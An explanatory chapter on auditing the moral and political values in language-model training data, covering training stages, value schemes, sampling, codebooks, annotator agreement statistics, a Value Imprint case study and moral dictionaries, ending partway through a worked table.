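# Auditing the Values in AI Training Data

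## What it means to audit the values in training data

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It learns to do this from training data, which includes web pages, scientific papers, computer code and sample conversations. A large model may learn from trillions of tokens. People choose this text before training begins, and much of it contains judgements about how people should live. For example, a columnist attacks a tax, or a parent on a forum insists that children owe their teachers respect.

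An audit of the values in training data measures such judgements in the text itself. The auditor chooses a value scheme (a list of the values or positions to look for) and checks documents against it. This produces a value profile, which shows how often each value appears in the dataset and in which direction.

Auditing the values in training data is a recent practice. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) wrote in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that nobody had yet quantified the political content of training data, although researchers widely assume that a model's behaviour stems from it. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) had made a similar complaint in *Value Imprint* about the data that developers use to fit models to human preferences. Developers also have practical reasons to audit their data. A later section discusses one example, the business-skills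 data for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7.

### The stages of training and their data

Many developers release a finished model without its training data, but the Allen Institute for AI published the text for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. That text shows what an auditor would have to read.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. At each position t in a passage, the model assigns a probability p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) to the token that comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gave the actual text a high probability. This formula is the same for admirable and vile text, so the model is trained to predict an insult in the same way as a rebuttal of it.

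*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76 percent, academic PDFs 14 percent, code 7 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent. No person could read all of this, so curators work on large groups of documents. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and used automatic filters to discard about 85 percent of them, including spam, adult sites and pages in languages other than English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Software then sorted these into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team repeated some of the best documents up to seven times. To set the proportions of the topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would give the best test results. This sharply raised the share of science and software pages. The team was aiming for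 performance, but a mixture with more science pages probably contains less moral and political argument, so the values in the data may shift without anyone intending it.

Midtraining is a shorter stage of next-token prediction on documents that developers select to strengthen particular abilities. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and the later training of an assistant. Well over half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix came from sources that the team labels synthetic, which mostly means that other models wrote or rewrote the text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of 45 percent coding material, 30 percent science and mathematics, 15 percent general knowledge, and 10 percent pretraining data, which was included to preserve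 what the model already knew. Beam's developers used many open models to rewrite and check the text so that no single model's quirks would dominate. Auditors of midtraining data are therefore often measuring the habits of other language models, and only indirectly those of people on the web.

Up to this point the model only continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant, usually starting with prompts and example responses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that follows Olmo 3's recipe for this stage, lists 2.1 million such examples, including about 302,000 from a collection of real chatbot conversations and 228,000 on using software tools. Another 150,000 examples are preference data, which pair each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. For example, if a user writes that a manager wants an invoice backdated, the chosen response might advise the user to refuse and keep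 a record, while the rejected one might advise doing as the manager asks. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so the same wording can push a model in opposite directions depending on whether it appears in the chosen or the rejected response.

Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Ceron and colleagues left this stage of Olmo 3 out of their audit because its data is mainly mathematics and code.

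### Endorsing, reporting and mentioning a value

Normative content is text that says or implies what is good, right, permitted or desirable, as opposed to merely describing facts. Recognising it takes more than spotting moral words. Compare these invented sentences:

- "Children owe their parents obedience." The writer endorses a value.
- "Most villagers told the interviewer that children owe their parents obedience." The writer reports that other people hold it.
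- "Our terrier starts obedience classes on Monday." The writer mentions a moral word and makes no moral claim.

A program that counts the word "obedience" can give passages the same score even when they say different things about it. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in real text. They used a dictionary of about 3,000 morality-indicating words to collect German passages from seven genres, then identified which passages invoke a moral value to support a demand. One passage accuses a mayor of ignoring child poverty in favour of prestige projects and calls for politicians to be held accountable for the waste. Another says that researchers collected data on child poverty. Both contain the moral vocabulary, but only the first uses a moral value to support a demand.

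Neutral passages outnumbered moralising ones in every genre. The exact proportion depended on how carefully people checked. Moralising passages made up 18 percent of most of the corpus, but 45 percent of a test portion whose neutral passages experts had reviewed again. A quick reading probably misses many of them, partly because the demand was implicit in 47 percent of cases. For example, one passage noted that women still earn less than men, despite the constitution's guarantee of equality. It contains no "should", but the annotators took it as a demand for equal pay.

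Quotations can also mislead an auditor. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to hateful or false claims online and the replies that rebut them. For example, one person writes that feminism is a divisive force in society, and another repeats the phrase to reject it. Across 1,826 such pairs, the claim and reply shared an average of 3.4 consecutive words. An auditor who matches phrases would count the rebuttal as more support for the claim.

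Some texts are borderline under any method. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a page describing a country's tax system, which reads as information but becomes political with slightly more emphasis on the system's inefficiencies. Even experts draw that line inconsistently. An audit should also count reports of other people's values separately, because a model may learn from them what people commonly believe, whether or not it comes to express those beliefs as its own.

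### Choosing what to look for

Much research on morality in language models takes its list of values from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. According to the theory, people everywhere share several innate moral intuitions, on which each culture builds its own virtues and institutions. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the original five with their opposites: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. Sanctity, which some authors call purity, covers piety, chastity and cleanliness. Liberty, whose opposite is oppression, was added later. The foundations appeal to auditors partly because liberals and conservatives rely on them differently. In the four studies of *Liberals and conservatives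 rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five more equally.

The list of foundations is not settled. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* calls the evidence for a five-part model mixed, though it accepts that people distinguish harm, fairness and loyalty. In 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) discusses a rival theory that treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Unlike the foundations, that theory has separate categories for family ties, reciprocity, bravery and property, but it has none for purity. A more basic limitation for an audit is that a foundation identifies a type of concern but not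 the conclusion a writer draws from it. Two writers on abortion may both appeal to care, one for the woman and one for the fetus, and both texts get the same label.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz starts from goals instead of moral intuitions. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle where neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible and values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing novelty, for example, tends to undermine tradition. Schwartz cites support for this structure from 67 nations, and he, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 values in *Refining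 the theory of basic individual values*. However, the circle describes trade-offs within a person's life, so a corpus by millions of writers can be full of both tradition and novelty without contradiction.

Schwartz's scheme includes pleasure and ambition, which moral foundations theory leaves out. But Schwartz deliberately separates values from norms and attitudes about specific actions, so a rule such as "never read another person's letters" has no obvious place in his scheme.

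Political schemes record positions. Ceron and colleagues sort documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, and then record whether each one supports or opposes a position on eight policy issues:

- stronger protection of the environment
- a more generous welfare state
- tighter limits on migration
- a tough line on law and order
- a free-market economy
- restraint in public finances
- a socially liberal society
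- openness towards other countries

The researchers concede that a single left-right axis is a simplification, and that centrism, which they label "neutral", is itself an ideology. Their scheme also doesn't capture nonpartisan moral content, such as a plea to keep promises.

An auditor can also draw the list of values from the texts themselves. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, automatically extract statements of value from texts and assess which texts agree or conflict with them. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) pools four preference datasets, extracts the values that the responses express and keeps 15 of them, each with at least 500 examples. A list made this way suits its data but leaves out values that hardly anyone in the data expresses, so the audit cannot report that they are missing.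 Obi and colleagues avoided this by searching nine academic journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on human values. Their seven headings are information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice and rights. No heading names loyalty, tradition or purity, so the literature has gaps too.

### Auditing data, testing models and tracing behaviour

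Researchers also use the same schemes to question finished models, which is different from auditing training data. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave a 30-item moral foundations questionnaire to two early models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Most versions scored closest to politically conservative people, and the researchers suggested that the training data might lean slightly conservative. Ceron and colleagues later counted documents in the data of three other model families and found more left-leaning than right-leaning ones in every dataset. Because the datasets differ, the count does not refute the earlier guess, but it is a good reason to read the data instead of inferring its contents from a model's answers.

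In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave newer models 116 short scenes, most depicting a moral violation. On average, the models judged breaches of care and fairness more severely than a sample of Americans did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Kirgis states that the experiment cannot show at which stage of training these differences arose. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) has a similar limit. On Schwartz's ten values, models from different developers cluster tightly at the edge of the human range, but we cannot tell from their scores alone whether shared data is the cause.

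Tracing works backwards from a known behaviour, such as a particular answer, to the training examples behind it. The open release of Olmo 3 makes this possible even for chains of reasoning. An audit needs no known behaviour and can take place before a model exists.

"Training data auditing" can also mean determining whether a model learned from a given text, which has nothing to do with values. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) does this using the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens.

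### Content, effect and the case for change

People who commission an audit may want to know what the data contains, what a model will learn from it, or whether to change it. Reading the data and counting what appears in it answers only the first question.

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 preference pairs about workplace problems and finds that in 300 of them, one of the two responses tells the user to defer to a manager. The auditor can correctly report that deference to authority appears in 30 percent of the pairs. If the deferential response is chosen in 150 of those pairs and rejected in the other 150, a model might learn no general lesson about deference. But if the chosen cases all concern safety rules and the rejected ones all concern false invoices, the model might learn to tell lawful instructions from unlawful ones, which can't be inferred from the 30 percent figure. It might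 also learn something else, for example that chosen responses tend to be longer.

Real audits face the same difficulty. Obi and colleagues examined both chosen and rejected responses in a large preference dataset from Anthropic, so their totals show which values appear but not which ones training would reward. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* partly avoids the problem by requiring that a value appear in only one of the two responses in a pair. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) treats the effect on the model as a separate prediction task. An auditor reads a fine-tuning dataset and predicts what surprising behaviour, if any, it would induce. The researchers then score the prediction using the fine-tuned model's actual responses as evidence.

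Two organizations could agree on every number in the audit, and correctly predict what the model would learn from the 1,000 pairs, but still disagree about what to do with them. A hospital that wants an assistant for ward staff might keep every example of deference to safety rules and add more, while a charity that advises whistleblowers might remove half of those examples.

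## Sampling a dataset and labelling its values by hand

To measure the values in a dataset by hand, an auditor chooses a value scheme, decides what counts as one item, draws a sample, writes labelling rules (a codebook), has several people label the items, and measures how far they agree. Choices at each step can change the result, sometimes by more than the differences the auditor hopes to detect.

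### Choosing the unit

The unit is the piece of text that receives a label, such as a sentence, a document, a response or a pair of responses. Suppose the writer of a 40-sentence article about school discipline tells pupils in one sentence to obey their teachers. An auditor who labels sentences finds deference to authority in 1 of 40 units (2.5 percent), while an auditor who labels documents finds it in 1 of 1 (100 percent). Both figures are correct for the same article, so readers cannot compare audits that use different units.

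Short units also lose context. A sentence that quotes an opponent looks like an endorsement if the rebuttal comes in the next sentence. Becker and colleagues used five-sentence passages and acknowledge that some may cut off part of the argument. Long units avoid this problem but often contain several values, so the labeller has to summarise. With preference data, the auditor can label each response separately or ask which of the two shows more of a value. The comparison is closer to what training will reward.

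### Drawing the sample

Labelling documents by hand is slow. An annotator hired by Ceron and colleagues took 22 hours to label 200 documents for eight policy issues, or almost seven minutes per document. At that speed, one person would need about 52,000 hours to label the 473,837 documents that the team sampled from Olmo 3's pretraining data, so the team used language models to label them. Auditors who label by hand usually label a few thousand items at most.

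The simplest fair sample gives every document the same chance of selection. Reservoir sampling, which Ceron's team used, does this in a single pass, without counting the documents first or holding them all in memory. To sample N documents, the program keeps the first N it reads. After that, it keeps the i-th document with probability N/i, and each document it keeps replaces a randomly chosen one in the sample.

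With a reservoir of two, the third document enters with probability 2/3 and replaces one of the first two, chosen at random. Each of the first two therefore survives with probability 1 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, so all three documents have the same chance of being in the sample. The same reasoning applies at every later step. With a reservoir of N, a document that was in the reservoir with probability N/(i − 1) survives the arrival of document i with probability 1 − 1/i, so its chance of still being in the sample is the product, N/i.

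The sampling error depends on the number of documents in the sample, n, and the share that carry the label, p. The 95 percent margin is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the Olmo 3 sample, 3.84 percent of the documents were left-leaning, which gives

1.96 × √(0.0384 × 0.9616 / 473,837) ≈ 0.00055,

or about 0.055 percentage points either way. The size of the full dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. With only 1,000 documents the margin would be 1.2 points, which is still enough to show that left-leaning documents are a small minority.

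This margin covers only the error from random sampling. If labellers wrongly marked 1 percent of the remaining documents as left-leaning, the total would rise by almost one percentage point, about 17 times the sampling error.

Rare values are much harder to measure. If 1 document in 100,000 expresses a value, a sample of 473,837 will contain about five such documents. An auditor who finds five can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.3 and 2.5 per 100,000. Five documents are also too few to show how people usually write about the subject. Yet at a rate of 1 in 100,000, Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents would include about 97,000 that express the value.

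Stratified sampling helps when the auditor has some idea which parts of the dataset to examine. The auditor divides the dataset into groups, or strata, such as web pages, academic papers and Wikipedia, and samples each one separately. The estimated share of documents with a given label is W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …, where each W is a group's share of the dataset and each p is the share of that group's sampled documents with the label. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply so little of Olmo 3's pretraining text that a uniform sample of 1,000 documents would contain hardly any of their pages. A stratified sample could include 200 of their pages without exaggerating their weight in the overall estimate.

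### Searching for rare values

An auditor can use a search tool to create a useful stratum. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools to count and search the contents of ten training corpora. Their search tool indexes which documents contain each word, so it can answer a query without rereading the corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a tool that counts exact phrases and retrieves documents that match combinations of them. An auditor studying corporal punishment could search for documents containing "spare the rod" and either "son" or "daughter". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) offers exact-match search over 45.6 terabytes of text through a web page.

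These tools find only the wording the auditor thinks to search for, and they return quotations and rebuttals along with endorsements. Browsing the most frequent phrases instead helps little, because many have no content. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common ten-token sequences were often rows of punctuation or standard website text.

Searching works better combined with sampling. Suppose a search flags 100,000 documents out of 10 million. The auditor labels 500 flagged documents and finds the value in 200 of them, then labels 500 unflagged documents and finds it in 1. The estimate for the whole dataset is 0.4 × 100,000 + 0.002 × 9,900,000 = 59,800 documents, or 0.6 percent. Without weighting the two groups by size, the estimate would be 201 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. A third of the weighted estimate comes from a single unflagged document, so it makes sense to label more unflagged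 documents next.

Many labelled collections have no such correction. For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues wanted examples of all five moral foundations, but moral content was rare even in tweets about protests and elections. For each of seven topics, they scored tweets by their similarity to ten sets of moral words, one for each virtue (such as care) and each vice (such as harm). They took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each set and added 500 with scores near zero. The resulting 35,108 tweets are useful for training classifiers, but the share that express loyalty doesn't measure how common loyalty is on Twitter. Similarly, the proportions in Becker and colleagues' corpus apply only to passages that contain a word from their moral dictionary.

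### Weighting documents by exposure

Models train on some documents more often than others. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the documents in The Pile, an open training corpus, were duplicates, which they attribute to deliberate oversampling of some sources. Olmo 3's developers also repeated some of their best documents. A sample from the final training mix includes these repeats, but an auditor who samples from the collection before repetition has to weight each document by the number of times it is repeated.

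Document length matters too, because a model trains on tokens. In C4, another web corpus, the New York Times supplied the most pages, but Google's patent site supplied the most tokens. To account for both length and repetition, an auditor can weight each document by its token count multiplied by the number of times it will appear in training.

The effect can be large. A dataset might contain 9,000 forum posts of 200 tokens each, shown once in training, and 1,000 essays of 2,000 tokens each, shown seven times. If a value appears in 5 percent of the posts and 30 percent of the essays, it appears in 750 of the 10,000 documents, or 7.5 percent. Weighted by exposure, the share is 27 percent, because the essays account for 14 million of the 15.8 million training tokens.

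The weighted figure has its own problems. It counts every token of an essay even if only one paragraph expresses the value, and training on a document seven times doesn't necessarily affect a model seven times as much as training on it once. Counting each document once makes more sense for questions about whose writing a dataset includes. An audit should give both figures when they differ this much.

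### Writing the codebook

A codebook explains how to apply the scheme to difficult text. Under Hoover and colleagues' guide, labellers first decide whether a tweet has any moral content. If it does, they record the most relevant foundation and then any others that apply. The guide lists typical words for each label, such as "duty" and "law" for authority. Labellers are also meant to keep a log of hard cases for discussion.

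Much of the guide concerns how much labellers should infer beyond what a text states. One example tweet calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". A secular liberal who wrote this might be complaining about women's rights, which belongs under fairness, while a conservative Christian might be expressing concern for purity. In another example, the writer threatens to murder a dog because it is too cute, which is clearly not a statement about harm. The guide tells labellers to rely mainly on explicit wording and to infer an author's intentions only when they have strong grounds. This makes labels more consistent, but labellers will record fewer values than under Becker and colleagues' rules, which count implied demands. Two teams could therefore report different amounts of moral content in the same text without either making a mistake.

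An audit of training data also needs labels for how each text treats a value. For deference to authority, the labels might be "supports", "opposes", "reports someone else's view", "only mentions the word" and "absent".

It is best to try out a codebook before using it. Becker's team had six annotators practise on 200 passages, then revised the codebook wherever categories proved ambiguous.

### Measuring agreement

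If two people label the same documents independently, the share of identical labels is a poor guide to the quality of the codebook. When a value is rare, two labellers can agree on almost everything simply by marking nearly every document "absent". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each labeller assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table shows two invented cases in which two people label 100 documents.

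| | Rare value | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it as present | 6 | 46 |
| Only the first labeller marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second labeller marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Neither marks it | 86 | 46 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 | 0.84 |

For the rare value, each labeller marks 10 documents, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.56. The lower score makes sense because the labellers agreed on only 6 of the 14 documents in which at least one of them saw the value.

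Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead, using the formula α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. In the rare case, the observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.08. The expected disagreement Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 would differ. With 20 "present" and 180 "absent" labels, Dₑ is (2 × 20 × 180) / (200 × 199) = 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.181 = 0.56. With two labellers and complete data, alpha and kappa are almost the same. Alpha is more flexible because it also works with many labellers, missing labels and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

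Both measures can look alarmingly low when a value is rare. Hoover and colleagues therefore reported Fleiss's kappa, a version for several labellers, alongside a score adjusted for rarity. For purity in tweets about Hurricane Sandy, kappa was 0.16 and the adjusted score was 0.91. The adjusted score is high mainly because labellers agreed that most tweets had nothing to do with purity, so kappa is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how much purity a dataset contains.

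Agreement also depends on the text. The kappa for authority was 0.54 in tweets about Black Lives Matter but −0.01, slightly worse than chance, in tweets from the 2015 Baltimore protests. An auditor therefore has to measure agreement on the dataset being audited, even if another project got a good score with the same scheme.

High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because annotators with the same training can overlook the same things. Two linguists in Becker and colleagues' project reached a kappa of 0.71 when deciding which passages moralise, but the expert review described earlier still added 278 moralising examples.

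### Who the annotators are, and what their disagreements mean

Hoover and colleagues published information about their annotators, which is unusual. All 13 were undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal and two as at least slightly conservative. On a scale from 0 to 5, their concern for care averaged 3.67 and their concern for purity 1.46. People who care little about purity might overlook it in a text, or might notice it more because it seems strange to them. To find out which, an auditor would need a second group of labellers with different views.

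*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. More careful work can remove noise, but removing signal would hide the fact that reasonable readers interpret the text differently. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes a compromise in which annotators trained together for consistency, but their instructors discouraged them from setting aside their own judgement just to match the others. The annotators also recorded how confident they were in each label, which makes it easier to tell a considered disagreement from a guess.

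Several recent studies suggest that much disagreement between labellers is not random. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that labellers disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples in two preference datasets, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced most disagreement to stable habits of individual labellers and to pairs of labellers who consistently agreed or disagreed with each other.

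Ren, Mitchell and Roughan tested the idea on the Twitter corpus in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026). They trained one model to predict labels from the tweet alone, and another to predict them from the tweet and the annotator's identity. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model predicts. Adding the annotator's identity raised the average F1 from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. The improvement was largest for purity (56.3 to 72.9) and smallest for fairness (69.7 to 74.9). The annotator's identity would not have helped if the disagreements were random slips.

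However, a predictable difference between annotators may not reflect a moral difference, since some people apply labels more readily than others. A simpler model that learned only each annotator's general leaning towards "virtue", "vice" or "absent" reached 66.8, and replacing what it had learned with the annotator's label frequencies worked about as well. Ren and colleagues also had no access to the annotators' political or moral questionnaires, so they could not check whether the differences followed people's beliefs.

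An auditor can investigate why labellers disagree by asking them to relabel some items a few weeks later. If they contradict their own earlier labels, the codebook probably needs revising. If each person sticks to a different answer, the disagreement belongs in the results. For example, if one labeller finds deference in 20 percent of documents and another finds it in 35 percent, reporting both figures is more informative than reporting the average of 27.5 percent.

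Most audits still need a single label per document, and the rule for combining votes affects how often a value is counted. Hoover and colleagues counted a value as present if at least half of the annotators marked it. Among election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61 percent of the labels that passed this test were ties, so requiring more than half would have removed them. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) uses the same tweets but counts a foundation if even one annotator marked it. If three labellers each mark 10 percent of a dataset and never choose the same document, the one-vote rule gives a share of 30 percent and the majority rule gives zero.

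### A worked case: Value Imprint

Obi and colleagues' Value Imprint project includes every step described so far. To build their value scheme, they collected 2,361 articles from nine journals and kept 120, excluding most of the rest because they judged them irrelevant to AI. They assigned each article one main value and grouped the values under the seven headings listed earlier. They acknowledge that the resulting scheme is mainly Western.

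The researchers labelled individual conversations from Anthropic's public preference dataset, which contains each conversation in two versions, one with the chosen reply and one with the rejected reply. The five labellers came from one American university, and their nationalities were Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani. They discussed the scheme and practised using it, then independently labelled the same 200 conversations and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. They then labelled 6,501 randomly sampled conversations, giving each the value that seemed dominant.

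The team trained a classifier on 80 percent of these labelled items and tested it on the rest. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a small language model often used for sorting text. For each value, the table shows the hand-labelled results and the classifier's F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Value | Items | Share | Classifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 37.0% | 0.831 |
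| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% | 0.649 |
| Justice and rights | 203 | 3.1% | 0.883 |

Obi and colleagues then applied the classifier to all 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's dataset, counting chosen and rejected versions separately. They also applied it to 19,578 items from OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, a set of questions and answers, and 52,002 from Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions and responses. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84 percent to be correct. The next table shows the two most common values and the least common.

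| Value | Anthropic, chosen | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The researchers concluded that the datasets focus on information and knowledge and underrepresent social and civic values such as justice. They worry that models trained on such data may handle situations involving those values poorly.

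The conclusion depends heavily on whether "information seeking" is a value. In one item with this label, a user asks where to get a flu vaccination and the assistant suggests a clinic. The label describes the purpose of the question. In an item labelled "duty and accountability", by contrast, the assistant expresses a moral judgement by telling a user who wants to rob a dentist that this is a bad idea. Answering questions fully is arguably a value too, and a developer who wants a helpful assistant would probably agree. But the "information seeking" label fits almost any practical question, so it cannot show whether a dataset reflects a high regard for information or merely contains many questions.

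The scheme also has no "none of these" label, so every item must fall under one of the seven headings. If we treat the two information categories as topics and set them aside, 2,099 items remain, or 32 percent of the sample. Duty is then the largest category, with 29 percent of those items, and justice rises from 3 percent to almost 10 percent. The same labels would then support a different conclusion, that about a third of the conversations raise a moral or social value, most often duty.

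Giving each item only one label has a similar effect. A question about losing weight, which the team labelled as well-being, is also a request for practical information. Obi and colleagues recognise that conversations often involve several values and that choosing the dominant one is subjective. Hoover and colleagues had found that annotators agreed far less on which value was dominant than on which values were present. They recommend recording every value that appears. The 3.1 percent for justice therefore covers only the conversations in which justice seemed most important, and it could play some part in many more.

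If the 200 test items resembled the full sample, about 135 concerned information or knowledge and only about six concerned justice, so the alpha of 0.85 mostly reflects how well the team could recognise the common categories. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about justice should include more justice items in the test and report agreement for each value.

The labels also don't record whether a reply supports or opposes a value. In one conversation, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggests redefining the word "woman". The team labelled this "civility and tolerance" and noted that the reply could cause harm. They were right to flag the reply, but it counts the same in the totals as one that defends tolerance.

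The classifier adds its own errors. Justice made up 3.1 percent of the hand-labelled sample of Anthropic's data, with a sampling error of about 0.4 points, but the classifier assigned that label to only 1.76 percent of the same dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The classifier's high F1 for justice, 0.883, is uncertain because it comes from only about 40 test items. The 0.04 percent figure for the WebGPT data amounts to about eight items, far too few to interpret when 16 percent of all labels may be wrong. The finding that WebGPT contains mostly general-knowledge questions is much safer, because no plausible error rate would overturn a majority of 78 percent.

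Unlike the hand-labelled totals, the classifier's results separate chosen from rejected versions, so they could show what the preference data rewards. The two profiles are almost identical. This might mean that raters did not favour any of the seven values, or it might be a product of the method. The two versions of a conversation usually differ only in the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. If the software cut off the end of longer conversations, as such software usually does by default, the reply that the rater was judging was often missing from the classifier's input. Even when the reply was included, the label may have depended more on the user's question, which is the same in both versions.

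An auditor could settle this with a small study by hand. They could draw 1,000 pairs, hide which reply the rater chose, and ask labellers which reply shows more respect for people's rights, with "no difference" as an option. If the labellers saw a difference in 100 pairs, and the rater had chosen the more respectful reply in 70 of them, that would suggest raters tended to prefer respect for rights. The margin of error on that 70 percent would be about nine percentage points. If raters had chosen the more respectful reply in only about 50 of the 100 pairs, the value would be present in the data, but there would be no sign that raters preferred it.

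## Measuring values with moral word lists and word embeddings

The easiest way to build a value profile is to count how often the words on an existing moral word list occur in the data. Other methods replace exact matches with embeddings, which represent words or texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. Neither approach requires a newly labelled sample, but an auditor who doesn't check results by hand won't know how often they are wrong.

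### Three moral dictionaries

Graham, Haidt and Nosek created the original Moral Foundations Dictionary for their 2009 work on liberals and conservatives. *Twentieth century morality*, which used the dictionary to study moral language from 1900 to 2007, describes how six researchers built it. They collected associations, synonyms and antonyms for each foundation, then deleted words that were only distantly related or had a mainly non-moral meaning, such as "just". This left 295 words and word stems, with separate lists of virtues and vices for each foundation and another list for morality in general. Twenty terms appeared on more than one list.

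Version 2.0 is much larger, averaging about 210 words per category according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*. For example, "compassion" is listed under care, "brutality" under harm, "duty" under authority, and "overthrowing" under subversion.

In both versions a word is either on a list or not. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), published in 2021, gives words graded scores instead. Its developers recruited Americans online and gave them news articles to read. For each article, a participant received one foundation at random and highlighted the passages that seemed to reflect it. The score of word w for foundation f is

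p(w, f) = times participants highlighted w for f / times participants assigned f saw w.

If people looking for care and harm saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its score for that foundation would be 0.8. The dictionary covers 3,270 words and is based on highlights by 510 people. Each word also has a sentiment score from −1 to 1 for each foundation. A program calculated these from the emotional tone of the highlighted passages that contained the word.

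### Scoring sentences by hand

With a simple list, an auditor usually reports the share of words that match:

share = matching words / all words.

The eMFD scores a document by averaging p(w, f) over the matching words only. The scoring software, sanlab-ntu's *eMFDscore*, also reports the ratio of moral to non-moral words. An auditor needs both numbers, because a 5,000-word shopping guide with one moral word can get the same average as a sermon.

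The table applies both formulas to five invented sentences, using a four-word authority list with invented graded scores: "obey" (0.4), "duty" (0.3), "respect" (0.2) and "order" (0.1).

| Sentence | Matches | Share of words | Average graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children have a duty to obey their teachers. | duty, obey | 2/8 = 25% | 0.35 |
| Children have no duty to obey their teachers. | duty, obey | 2/8 = 25% | 0.35 |
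| My father's rule was "respect and obey", and I have spent years unlearning it. | respect, obey | 2/14 = 14% | 0.30 |
| The nurse put the files in order and went off duty. | order, duty | 2/11 = 18% | 0.20 |
| When a teacher says sit down, you sit down. | none | 0% | none |

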